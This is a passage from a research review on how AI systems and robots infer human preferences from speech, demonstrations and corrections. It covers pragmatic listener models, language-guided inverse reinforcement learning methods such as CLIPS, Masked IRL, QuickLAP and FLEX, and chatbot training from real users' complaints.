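The first term favours messages that would get the listener to book the best flight on offer now, while the second favours messages that describe the customer's preferences regardless of which flights are on offer. Lin and colleagues call α the speaker's "nearsightedness" and set it to 0.5.

They tested the model by using the preferences it had inferred to choose from 1,000 new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time:

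| What the learner uses | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| First term only (the flight the message points to) | 52.8% |
| Second term only (the message as a description) | 57.8% |
| Both terms | 59.1% |
| The exact weights of three random features, and nothing about the rest | 60.2% |

The customers' messages were nearly as informative as knowing exactly how they felt about three of the eight features. Versions of the model that inferred preferences directly from a message, without considering what else the customer could have said, scored only about 53%. All these results probably overstate how well the method works, because Lin and colleagues evaluated it on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which people communicated best.

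The model often can't distinguish whether "i like the cheap jetblue flight" describes a general preference or just identifies one of the three flights. Accuracy rose to 62.9% when Lin and colleagues used whichever term worked better for each message, although there would be no way to identify the better term in a real conversation. A learner would therefore benefit from inferring how far ahead the speaker was thinking.

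### Instructions and descriptions

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, made this the centre of their model. A guide advises a tourist who is picking mushrooms. The guide can give an *instruction*, such as "take the spotted red one", or a *description*, such as "green is worth +2". The tourist will visit $H$ patches, of which the guide can see only the first, and has to manage with that single piece of advice. A large $H$ means that the tourist will act alone for longer. The guide chooses the sentence with the highest value:

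$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\, U_{\text{this patch}}(u) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{later patches}}(u)$$

In the experiment, a green mushroom is worth 2 points, a red one 0 and a blue one −2. Being spotted adds 1 point, being solid adds nothing, and being striped takes away 1. Each patch contains three of the nine possible mushrooms. Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2). Using the study's model of a literal listener, we can calculate the average points per patch from three things the guide might say:

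| Advice | This patch | Later patches | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | **0.73** | 0.84 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.33 | 1.28 | −0.33 | 0.47 | **0.87** |

The instruction is perfect for the first patch, but only a third of later patches contain a spotted red mushroom, and in the others the tourist has to guess. The description of green is useless in the first patch, which has no green mushrooms. But 76% of all possible patches have at least one, so the description is more useful when the tourist will visit three more patches alone. Even the best instruction, to take the spotted green mushroom, would earn an average of only 0.75 per later patch. An agent therefore needs to know what makes an option good, unless it is constantly supervised.

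Sumers and colleagues tested this with 99 participants, who each advised 28 tourists by choosing what to say from drop-down menus. Almost all participants used both instructions and descriptions, but they mostly gave instructions when a tourist was visiting only the visible patch, and descriptions when the tourist had one or three more patches to visit.

After hearing this advice, a literal listener earned 0.79 per patch in later patches, where perfect choices would earn 1.75. A pragmatic listener that inferred both the mushrooms' values and the number of patches the guide had in mind earned 0.94. Most of the improvement came from instructions. A literal listener can use "take the spotted red one" only when it finds that mushroom, while a pragmatic listener infers which values would have made it the best choice. Because guides prefer instructions when they are thinking only about the present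 patch, the pragmatic listener also avoids generalising too much from one.

When told the true number of patches, the listener earned 0.93, slightly less than when it had to infer the number, apparently because participants didn't always plan as far ahead as the theory assumes. Sumers and colleagues also found that participants regularly gave a true description when an exaggeration would have earned more under the theory. In the example above, the false claim that spotted mushrooms are worth 2 would earn 0.81 when H = 2, more than any of the three honest sentences in the table. A learner could use this honesty, since it makes the stated numbers more informative than the model assumes.

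The mushroom results are somewhat at odds with the earlier warning in Milli and Dragan's *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) against assuming that everyone is teaching. A listener that always assumed the guide was thinking about four patches earned 0.91, and one that always assumed a single patch earned 0.83. This may be because two of the three kinds of itinerary included later patches, which gave most guides a reason to teach.

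### Features that nobody listed

In all three studies, the reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already knows. Later work often keeps this assumption. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reuses the mushrooms and the FlightPref messages, and *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses a flight task with four known features.

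A fixed list of features makes the mathematics easy, but it limits what a learner can take from a sentence. One FlightPref customer wrote that they liked long stopovers because they left time to rest or sightsee. The list includes the length of the longest stop but has no place for the reason the customer gave. A learner can therefore infer that this customer likes long stops, but not that they would dislike a night on an airport bench, which would allow neither.

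Some preferences may not break down into features. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but doesn't otherwise care how bouncy, large or colourful a ball is. They also assume that the learner can match each phrase to the correct feature, which they admit is difficult when descriptions are ambiguous. For flights, they used a language model, GPT-4, to do the matching, but it could choose only from a list of eight features.

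The speaker and the learner may not perceive the same features. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared people who taught by demonstration with people who taught by chat, and varied whether the teacher and the learner could see the same things. Language conveyed more precise information when it worked, but demonstrations held up better when the teacher and learner saw different things. For example, a robot that can't see ice can still copy the route of someone who walks around an icy patch, but it can't follow the instruction "avoid the shiny bits."

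### What the speaker could have said

In RSA, the choice set consists of the sentences the speaker could have said. If a designer forgets that travellers can ask for "the cheap one", everybody in the modelled example will have to say "JetBlue", so hearing "JetBlue" will leave the learner's belief at 0.5. In the mushroom experiment, the researchers knew the alternatives exactly because they had written the menus. For FlightPref, Lin and colleagues used a fixed set of short messages from their training data, leaving out any that contained digits. That is a reasonable approximation for a game about eight features, but not for open-ended conversation.

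Degen names scalability as one of the main challenges for RSA. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) note that researchers still commonly specify the alternatives by hand. They had language models propose the alternatives instead, which worked well in three case studies, although the models were less reliable at judging formal properties of the sentences. This could remove much of the manual work, but the speaker may have had different alternatives in mind.

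Researchers also have to decide what to conclude when a speaker leaves something out. The pragmatic learner in the coloured-shapes study treated unmentioned features as not useful, and Peng and colleagues make a similar assumption. Suppose someone prefers a lightweight green mushroom to a heavy red one and mentions only the colour. Peng and colleagues then add a second comparison, between a heavy green mushroom and a lightweight red one, and assume that the person would still choose the green one.

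In simulations, using this assumption produced accurate rewards from fewer comparisons, especially when only a few features mattered. A study with 36 participants gave similar results. The assumption also fits some of the teaching in *Show or Tell?*, where many teachers named the valuable pink circles immediately but mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless.

Treating silence as indifference is much less safe for flights. People may not mention the price because they think it's obvious they'd rather pay less. Suppose the learner considers three kinds of traveller equally likely: those who care only about the carrier, those who care only about the price, and those who care about both. They say just "JetBlue" 80%, 20% and 40% of the time respectively. Hearing it lowers the probability that the traveller cares about the price from 0.67 to 0.43, which is still far from zero.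 A learner that took silence for indifference would book this traveller a JetBlue flight even at twice the price. Peng and colleagues reduce the risk by assuming that unmentioned features don't matter for the particular values being compared, rather than that they never matter.

### Speakers who don't know what they want

The experimenters told the speakers in these studies what to prefer, because scoring the learners requires a correct answer. Peng and colleagues also gave participants in their user study a reward function, which the participants used to calculate how tasty each mushroom was. The experiments therefore show that people can communicate preferences they have just read on a screen, but not that they can describe their own equally well. Lin and colleagues list people's real preferences as a subject for future work.

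RSA can represent a speaker who is unsure. In an extension that Goodman and Frank describe, the speaker averages the value of a sentence over everything that might be true:

$$U(u; k) = \sum_w P(w \mid k)\, U(u; w)$$

Here $k$ is what the speaker knows. This works for travellers who realise they have no strong view about airlines, but not for those who are mistakenly sure they care about the airline.

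*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about how well people's stated preferences match their choices. Its 500 participants rated how they felt about four features of flights, then chose from three flights in each of five rounds. Although they were told to follow their stated preferences, their choices matched those preferences only 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Only about 40% of participants were consistent in at least four rounds.

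These figures don't show that people are wrong about themselves 40% of the time. Qiu and colleagues converted the ratings into a weighted sum, so someone who is indifferent to price up to \$400 but refuses to pay more could look inconsistent even if they knew exactly what they wanted. Some participants were probably also careless, since they weren't going to take the flights. Whatever the cause, a learner that relied on the ratings alone would often have predicted the wrong flight.

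Suppose each traveller has a 70% chance of being right about whether they care more about the carrier or the price, and chooses their words based on what they believe about themselves. Someone who really cares more about the carrier then says "JetBlue" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and someone who really cares more about the price says it with probability 0.38. Hearing the word moves the learner's belief to 0.62 instead of 0.8. Repetition helps less than before, because a mistaken traveller makes the same mistake each time. However often a traveller asks for JetBlue when it is also the cheapest, the learner's belief that they care more about the carrier cannot rise above 0.7.

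## What is gained by combining words with actions?

Just as words helped when a booking was ambiguous, a booking can help when travellers may be wrong about their own preferences. Suppose the learner believes with probability 0.7 that the traveller cares more about the carrier than the price, and the JetBlue flight costs \$90 more than its rival. With β = 2, and with the preferred flight worth 1 and the other 0, that probability rises to 0.95 if the traveller books JetBlue and falls to 0.24 if they book the cheaper flight.

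As with the driving styles, speech is better for conveying what matters, and action for conveying exact trade-offs. The learner can use the traveller's remarks to identify which differences between the flights to look at, then use the bookings to estimate how many dollars each is worth. Several recent methods combine speech and action in this way, using a large language model to process the sentences.

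### A language model as the observation model

A learner that uses both sources needs an observation model that assigns probabilities to sentences, and such a model is too large to write by hand. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Tan and colleagues, 2023) takes these probabilities from GPT-3. In its gridworld, a human and a robot work together to fetch one of four coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, each door needs a key of the same colour, and only the human can pick up gems. An onlooker reads one request from the human to the robot, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?", watches both of them move, and must infer which gem they want.

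For each gem, a planning algorithm first finds the cheapest joint plan for reaching it. A filter then discards ordinary steps and keeps the important things the robot has to do, such as unlocking the blue door. GPT-3 receives these actions in a formal notation, along with seven examples of how people phrase such requests. It doesn't have to write anything. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so multiplying its probabilities along the actual request shows how likely someone with this plan would be to put it that way. The onlooker's belief about the gem $g$ is then

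$$P(g \mid u, a_1, \dots, a_t) \;\propto\; P(g)\, P(u \mid \pi_g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid \pi_g)$$

where $u$ is the request, $\pi_g$ is the plan for that gem, and the probability of each action $a_i$ comes from the Boltzmann formula.

Suppose GPT-3 gives the request a probability of 0.02 if the plan involves the blue door and 0.0002 otherwise. The blue and yellow gems are near the blue door, the red gem is near the red door, and the human can reach the green gem without help. If the onlooker starts with a probability of 0.25 for each gem, the request raises blue and yellow to just under 0.50 each. Only the ratio of 0.02 to 0.0002 affects this update, not the size of either number. If the human then takes a step that is three times as likely on the way to the blue gem as to the yellow one, the probability of blue rises to about 0.75.

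Ying and colleagues showed 20 such scenes to 120 people, half of whom didn't see the requests. The table gives the average probability that the model and the participants assigned to the correct gem.

| | Start | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, request and actions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, actions only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| People, request and actions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, actions only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

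In these scenes, the request mainly saved time. It helped both the model and the participants early on, but by the end the actions alone had revealed nearly as much.

The model's judgements had a correlation of 0.965 with people's when both were given the requests and 0.925 when neither was, a close fit for a model with only one parameter tuned to the data. This fit shows that the model interprets requests much as human onlookers do, but Ying and colleagues wrote all the requests themselves, so it doesn't show that people who need a door unlocked would make them.

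### From watching to helping

Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, put the learner in the robot's place. Their system, CLIPS, allows for people who mention only part of what they need. It adds up the probability of the request over all the commands $c$ that the person might have had in mind:

$$P(u \mid \pi) = \sum_c P(u \mid c)\, P(c \mid \pi)$$

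CLIPS models each command as a random selection from the important actions in the plan, and uses a language model to compute $P(u \mid c)$, the probability of the utterance given the command. If someone asks for a red key but needs two to reach the gem, CLIPS fetches both. If someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", it fetches three of each.

A robot that helps, unlike one that only watches, could mistake its own behaviour for evidence of what the human wants. The joint plan includes the robot's moves, so a robot that had been standing still might conclude that the human wanted something that required no help. CLIPS therefore updates its beliefs only on what the human does and says.

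Tan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 gridworld problems and 25 household ones, such as laying a table. They also ran it with only one of the two sources:

| Average probability given to the true goal | Gridworld | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

In the gridworld, 100 human judges averaged 0.67. The robot took 26% more steps to reach the goal when it used only words, and 68% more when it used only actions, than when it used both. These differences are large, but the researchers deliberately included ambiguous and incomplete requests. They also allowed only one request per gridworld problem, because a second would have made the goal obvious. Combining words with actions can resolve such ambiguities, but the experiment didn't measure how often they come up in ordinary life.

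The choice of language model matters too. Tan and colleagues used older models that had not been trained as chat assistants, because these spread probability more widely across phrasings. If a model put nearly all its probability on one phrasing, a harmless difference in wording would count as strong evidence about what the speaker wanted.

CLIPS checks every possible goal in turn, which is practical here because there are only four gems, or 6 to 12 household goals. It learns little about trade-offs, though in the gridworld it considers four ways the human might weigh their own effort against the robot's.

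### Ruling out features

A robot arm has to bring someone a mug of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. In a demonstration, the demonstrator guides the mug away from the laptop and therefore closer to the person. A neural network trained on a few such paths may learn that the demonstrator likes the mug to be near people. If the demonstrator also says "Stay away from the laptop", those words are evidence against that explanation.

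*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) simulated people who could like, dislike or not care about each of five features: the mug's angle and its distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Excluding people who care about none of these leaves 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. A learner that knows the laptop is the only feature that matters has two left to consider.

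The robot doesn't receive these five features. It receives 19 numbers describing the positions of everything in the scene and the rotation of its gripper. GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant ($m_j = 1$) or irrelevant ($m_j = 0$). A network that takes both the state $s$ and the instruction $\ell$ then learns a reward $r$ by minimising

$$L_{\text{IRL}} + \lambda \sum_{s}\sum_{j=1}^{19} (1-m_j)\,\bigl|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\bigr|$$

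$L_{\text{IRL}}$ is the usual maximum entropy measure of how badly the reward explains the demonstrations, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state with random noise added to its $j$-th number. Training therefore penalizes the network whenever changing an irrelevant part of the state changes the reward.

The network can still use a number that GPT-4o wrongly marks as irrelevant, such as the laptop's position, if this improves the fit to the demonstrations by more than the penalty for using it. Hwang and colleagues also tried setting the numbers marked irrelevant to zero. That did well when the markings were perfect but poorly with GPT-4o's, since the network couldn't recover what GPT-4o had wrongly removed.

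Hwang and colleagues judged each method by how often its reward scored the better of two new paths higher. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than a network that received the same instructions without the markings, and that network needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it. The difference therefore comes from using the instructions to decide what is irrelevant. They didn't measure how many fewer demonstrations a method needs with instructions than without them.

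The simulated people also had unusually simple preferences. Every weight was 1, −1 or 0, so someone who disliked being near the laptop and being near the table disliked both equally. The experiment is good evidence that instructions can identify the relevant features, but it hardly tests whether demonstrations can then show how much of one thing a person would give up for another.

Demonstrations also helped to interpret the instructions. When an instruction was vague, such as "Stay away", GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggested what the person was avoiding. Across six simple preferences, its suggestions included the right one 76.4% of the time, whereas guessing would have succeeded between a third and a half of the time. When GPT-4o worked from the vague instructions, only 53% of the numbers it marked as relevant were relevant. That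 rose to 70% with GPT-5's clarifications and 79% with instructions that were clear from the start. However, Hwang and colleagues trained the reward network on the most accurate of five rounds of clarifications. Picking that round requires knowing the right answers, so the rewards learned from vague instructions probably look somewhat better than they would in practice.

In a further test, two experts guided a real robot arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The gap between the chosen path and the best available path was 45% smaller with Masked IRL than with the network without markings.

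### Combining a push with a remark

When a person pushed a robot arm away from a laptop and accidentally lifted it, the robot also learned to carry cups higher. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets the person explain the push while making it. GPT-4o receives the remark and a list of how the push changed each feature. For each feature $i$, it outputs whether the remark concerns that feature, a suggested change $\mu_i$ to the feature's weight, and its confidence in that suggestion.

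QuickLAP chooses the change in weight, $\delta_i$, that maximises

$$\delta_i\,\Delta\Phi_i \;-\; \frac{\delta_i^2}{2v_i} \;-\; \frac{(\mu_i-\delta_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $\Delta\Phi_i$ is how much the push changed the feature. The number $v_i$ controls how freely the weight can move, and it is close to zero for features the remark doesn't concern. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ is small when GPT-4o is confident and large when it isn't. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

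$$\delta_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\sigma_i^2/v_i + 1}$$

Suppose the person says "Keep it off my laptop" during the push, which cuts the time spent over the laptop by 4 seconds. The weight on height now hardly changes, because the remark doesn't concern height. For the laptop, let $v$ be 0.5 and GPT-4o's suggested change be −3. The weight then changes by −2.05 if $\sigma^2$ is 10, −2.33 if it is 1, and −2.83 if it is 0.1. As GPT-4o's confidence rises ($\sigma^2$ falls), the change moves from the −2 that the push alone would give towards the suggested −3.

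Abi Nader and colleagues tested combining words with actions in a driving simulator with up to six features. A simulated driver steered away from traffic cones and made one of six remarks, from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". The table shows the error in the learned weights after four corrections. In the middle column, the remark determines only which weights can change.

| Scene | Steering only | Steering, with the remark selecting features | QuickLAP | Reduction from steering only |
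|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Several of each, four lanes | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 35% |

The reduction of over 70% that the paper highlights therefore holds only for the two simplest scenes. Even vague remarks helped, though. Averaged over the scenes, the error was 0.51 with steering alone, 0.28 with "Be careful" and 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone". One correction with a remark also left less error than four corrections without one.

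In the simulator, leaving the steering out of the formula made almost no difference, as long as GPT-4o could still see what the steering had done. But when 15 non-experts used a real steering wheel, QuickLAP had significantly less error than either steering alone or the version that left steering out of the formula. The simulated remarks had neatly matched features on the list, whereas real people said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't. This is a good reason to suspect that simulations overestimate how much a learner can get from words alone. The participants also ranked QuickLAP first, though they didn't find it significantly easier to use.

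GPT-4o's input includes the effect of the push, but the formula treats the push and GPT-4o's suggested change as separate evidence. If the suggestion only repeated what the push implied, QuickLAP would count the same evidence twice. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that GPT-4o's suggestions and confidence levels are reasonably accurate and leave a formal test of this to future work.

QuickLAP also limits the change that GPT-4o can suggest for each feature to five times the change that the push made to it. This reduces the effect of GPT-4o's mistakes, but it also prevents a remark from affecting a feature that the push left unchanged. If a driver steers around a cone and adds "and keep away from cyclists" with no cyclist in sight, the car learns nothing about cyclists. QuickLAP therefore can't learn from remarks about situations that haven't arisen, although learning from such remarks was one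 of the main reasons for using language.

### Changing the list of features

QuickLAP can adjust only the weights of predefined features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, in which a language model rewrites the list of features after each correction, and maximum entropy IRL then learns the weights from demonstrations.

Suppose a robot keeps track of its distance from its destination and from a fridge, and someone tells it "Don't burn yourself on the stove." GPT-4o writes code for a new feature, the distance from the stove. It then broadens this feature to cover all sources of heat and removes the fridge feature. The robot can now learn to avoid a hot kettle that nobody mentioned.

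When a gridworld task required all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 on a scale where the best possible path scores 1 and the worst 0. A method that only added features scored 0.69, one that started with a long list and only removed features scored 0.83, and asking GPT-4o to rewrite the whole list at once scored 0.78. In separate trials of the individual edits, GPT-4o made the wrong addition 8.6% of the time, the wrong generalisation 5.7% of the time and the wrong removal 3.8% of the time. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit.

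Twelve people typed corrections for a simulated arm that had to carry coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball past various objects. They thought FLEX understood their intentions better than the methods that only added or only removed features. When the researchers combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX learned the right reward by the end of each series of five corrections.

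GPT-4o could generalise only to properties on a list supplied with each object, such as "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic" for the laptop, so it didn't have to think of "electronic" itself. A single sentence also may not make clear how far to generalise. Someone who says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop" probably cares about electronics in general, but they may not mind coffee on the old phone next to it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that relying on common sense works for widely shared preferences but not for personal or counterintuitive ones.

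FLEX also assumes that corrections contain no information about the weights. If someone says "Stay *even further* away from the laptop", FLEX can learn that the laptop matters but ignores "even further", so the demonstrations have to show how far is enough. QuickLAP can use those words, but GPT-4o has to turn them into a number.

A language model can help even when the person says nothing. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses GPT-4o to compare demonstrations with other possible paths and guess the purpose of the demonstrations, such as "pack art supplies". If a robot has learned to pack a paintbrush and then encounters modelling clay, GIFT treats the clay as the paintbrush and applies the reward it already learned. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, GIFT picked the preferred path more often than the next best method, by 7% in the two simpler tasks and 20% in the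 other two.

GIFT's success suggests that some of the benefit of these methods comes from what the language model already knows about people in general. That knowledge is a useful prior, but not evidence about the particular person. Packing a paintbrush also fits the purpose "pack painting supplies", which would exclude the clay. GIFT has no calibrated measure of confidence in its guess.

### How the methods compare, and what they do with contradictions

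| Method | What the language model does | What remains of IRL | Reported saving | When words and actions conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | Gives the probability of a request under each plan | A Boltzmann model of the person's actions | Shorter joint plans; no count of demonstrations saved | Multiplies the two probabilities |
| Masked IRL | Marks irrelevant parts of the state and clarifies vague instructions | Maximum entropy IRL with a neural network | Up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than with the same words but no markings | Demonstrations can outweigh the markings |
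| QuickLAP | Suggests changes to the weights, with a confidence for each | A Boltzmann model of corrections | One correction with a remark beats four without | The language model's confidence decides |
| FLEX | Rewrites the list of features | Maximum entropy IRL for the weights | The right reward after one or two corrections in simulation | Words decide the features and demonstrations decide the weights |

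We can't rank the methods by these savings, because each figure comes from a different task and a different comparison. Masked IRL, QuickLAP, FLEX and GIFT also come from the same research group at MIT, so it would be useful for other researchers to test them on their own tasks.

There is very little evidence about contradictions between words and actions. One participant in the QuickLAP study told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it. Suppose the steering lowers the feature for keeping clear of the obstacle by 1, the remark suggests raising its weight by 3, and $v$ is 1. The weight rises by 1 if $\sigma^2$ is 1, doesn't change if $\sigma^2$ is 3, and falls by 0.64 if $\sigma^2$ is 10. Whether the remark or the steering has more influence therefore depends on how confident GPT-4o is. Abi Nader and colleagues report that QuickLAP handled this case well, but they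 didn't test contradictions systematically.

Multiplying probabilities, as CLIPS does, can hide a contradiction. Suppose a person has two possible goals, A and B. Their words have a probability of 0.9 if they want A and 0.1 if they want B, while their actions have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Both products are 0.09, so a learner that started with a probability of 0.50 for each goal ends with the same probabilities, as if it had seen nothing. The average probability of the evidence under the two goals does reveal the contradiction, because it is 0.09 but would have been 0.41 if the words and actions had agreed. A learner that kept track of this average could ask the person what they meant.

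In the driving study, the mistake was clearly in the participant's steering rather than their words, because the researchers had already shown them how the car should drive. Nobody has that information about a driver on a real road. There, the same contradiction between words and actions could come from a cautious person who turned the wheel the wrong way or from a bold one who thinks they ought to sound careful.

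### From set tasks to people's own preferences

As in the studies of speech alone, the participants who taught QuickLAP and FLEX expressed preferences that the researchers had given them. Each study had 12 to 15 participants, which is enough to detect big differences between methods but too few to show how well the methods would work for the variety of things people want and the ways they say them.

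Words might be even more valuable when there are many more features. With 20 features that a person can like, dislike or not care about, there are about 3.5 billion possible preferences instead of 242. If the person names the two that matter, only four remain. But as with flights, people may care about features they don't mention. Someone who asks for a quiet flat near a park might not think to mention damp. Masked IRL's penalty would let demonstrations make up for the omission, but only if they included both damp and dry flats.

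The demonstrations needed to learn feature weights may not exist. A robot arm can repeat a task many times while someone corrects it, but most people move house only a few times in their lives. They can talk for hours about what they want from a home, so a learner could get a long list of features from them and still have hardly any choices from which to learn how much each feature matters.

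## Do today's language models learn preferences from ordinary conversation?

People already tell chatbots what they want from a home, a meal or a letter, and they object when a reply misses the point. But developers have mostly trained chatbots on separately collected comparisons, in which annotators read two replies to the same question and pick the better one. A neural network called a *reward model* learns to predict these choices using the Bradley–Terry model, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until its replies score well. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) is a common shortcut that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

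People who complain to a chatbot normally want something from it, unlike annotators, who usually have no use for the replies they compare. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues made an early attempt to learn from logged conversations in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They rewarded chatbots for signs of enjoyment such as laughter and positive sentiment, which made the chatbots more cheerful and polite but did not reliably raise their quality ratings.

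### What people say after a reply

Much of the later research uses WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who got free access in exchange for sharing them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the users' messages. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, 27% repeated a request with feedback, 5% repeated one without feedback, and 1% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages repeated a request with feedback.

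By that count, a little under half of all follow-up messages react to the previous reply. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in the great majority of follow-ups. Their sample is tiny, but the gap also suggests that researchers disagree about what counts as feedback. Feedback is also hard to detect automatically. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback they had marked, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

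### Does it help to know what the complaint was?

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from the content of a complaint than from the fact alone that somebody complained. They took 20,000 conversations with complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write a better reply to each original request. In one version they gave it only the request, and in the other they also gave it the old reply and the complaint. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, to give the new replies. The table shows the results for WildChat conversations.

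| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Replies written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Replies written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, but worsened them on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at what users haven't said instead of following the request closely. One of their example complaints is "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" A model that learns to add labels without being asked will please users who forgot to mention them, but not users who specified the plot exactly.

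Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the problem is the scoring, because language models are also the judges on these benchmarks. They had two models revise 1,000 replies that real users had complained about. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. The smaller Qwen3-8B did so 53% and 26% of the time. But a judge comparing the two revisions directly tended to choose the one written without the complaint. Even when only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose it just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

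The success rates for fixing real complaints are unreliable. A language model judged each revision against the complaint, which favours revisions written with that complaint in view. Its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (a score of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a cleaner test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model insert errors into good replies and write complaints about them. Agreement rose to 0.81, and complaints raised Gemini's success rate from 86% to 96% and Qwen's from 43% to 78%. A clear complaint about a definite error therefore helps a model fix it, but real users' complaints are often less clear.

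Gemini classified only 48% of the complaints as containing something that should apply to everyone asking the same question, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out the rest as matters of personal taste, like the vegan pasta. That is sensible when training one chatbot for everybody, but the excluded complaints are probably better evidence of what individual users want. Liu and colleagues did not separate the two kinds, so their models may have learned to apply some users' personal tastes to everyone.

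### Learning from dissatisfaction

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses complaints mainly as a sign that a reply was bad. It draws on WildFeedback, a set of WildChat conversations that GPT-4 labelled for satisfaction. About 12% of the conversations contained dissatisfaction and only 5% satisfaction, so the method was designed to need few satisfied users. The model is first trained on 491 cases where a revised reply turned a dissatisfied user into a satisfied one. It then writes a new reply to each request where the user was dissatisfied, and DPO makes the new reply more probable relative to the one the user disliked, without any check that the new reply is better.

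Two rounds of training with about 11,000 complaints raised a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. Some of that gain came from writing longer replies, since the length-corrected win rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from users. Wang and colleagues also ran the method on a dataset in which GPT-4, rather than users, had marked replies down. Their 14-billion-parameter model's best WildBench gain was 4.2 points with GPT-4's marks and 3.3 with users' complaints. The smaller model's best gains were 2.3 and 3.0. Results also changed little when the model wrote its new replies without seeing the complaint. DRIFT therefore seems to learn which replies to avoid while making little use of what people said was wrong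 with them.

### Writing down what a user likes

Jin and colleagues' reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI) keeps much more of what people say. A language model reads a user's past conversations and writes a short profile of their preferences, called a persona. The researchers then train Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of replies, always with the profile attached. In one version, the model rewrites a reply that the user complained about, and DPO trains the model to favour the rewrite over the original. The other version also covers requests that drew no complaint. The model writes 64 replies, and an existing reward model, given the profile, picks the best and worst as a training pair.

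Jin and colleagues tested the models on the later conversations of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 read each user's earlier conversations and judged whether the tested model's reply or ChatGPT's original reply suited that user better. The table shows how often the tested model's reply was judged better, overall and on personalisation alone.

| Training | Overall | Personalisation | Personalisation, with a profile in the prompt |
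|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 38.2% | 39.8% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the complaint | 46.3% | 52.5% | 54.6% |
| Rewrites made with the complaint | 52.0% | 54.6% | 62.5% |
| Replies ranked by the reward model | 51.3% | 61.0% | 62.3% |

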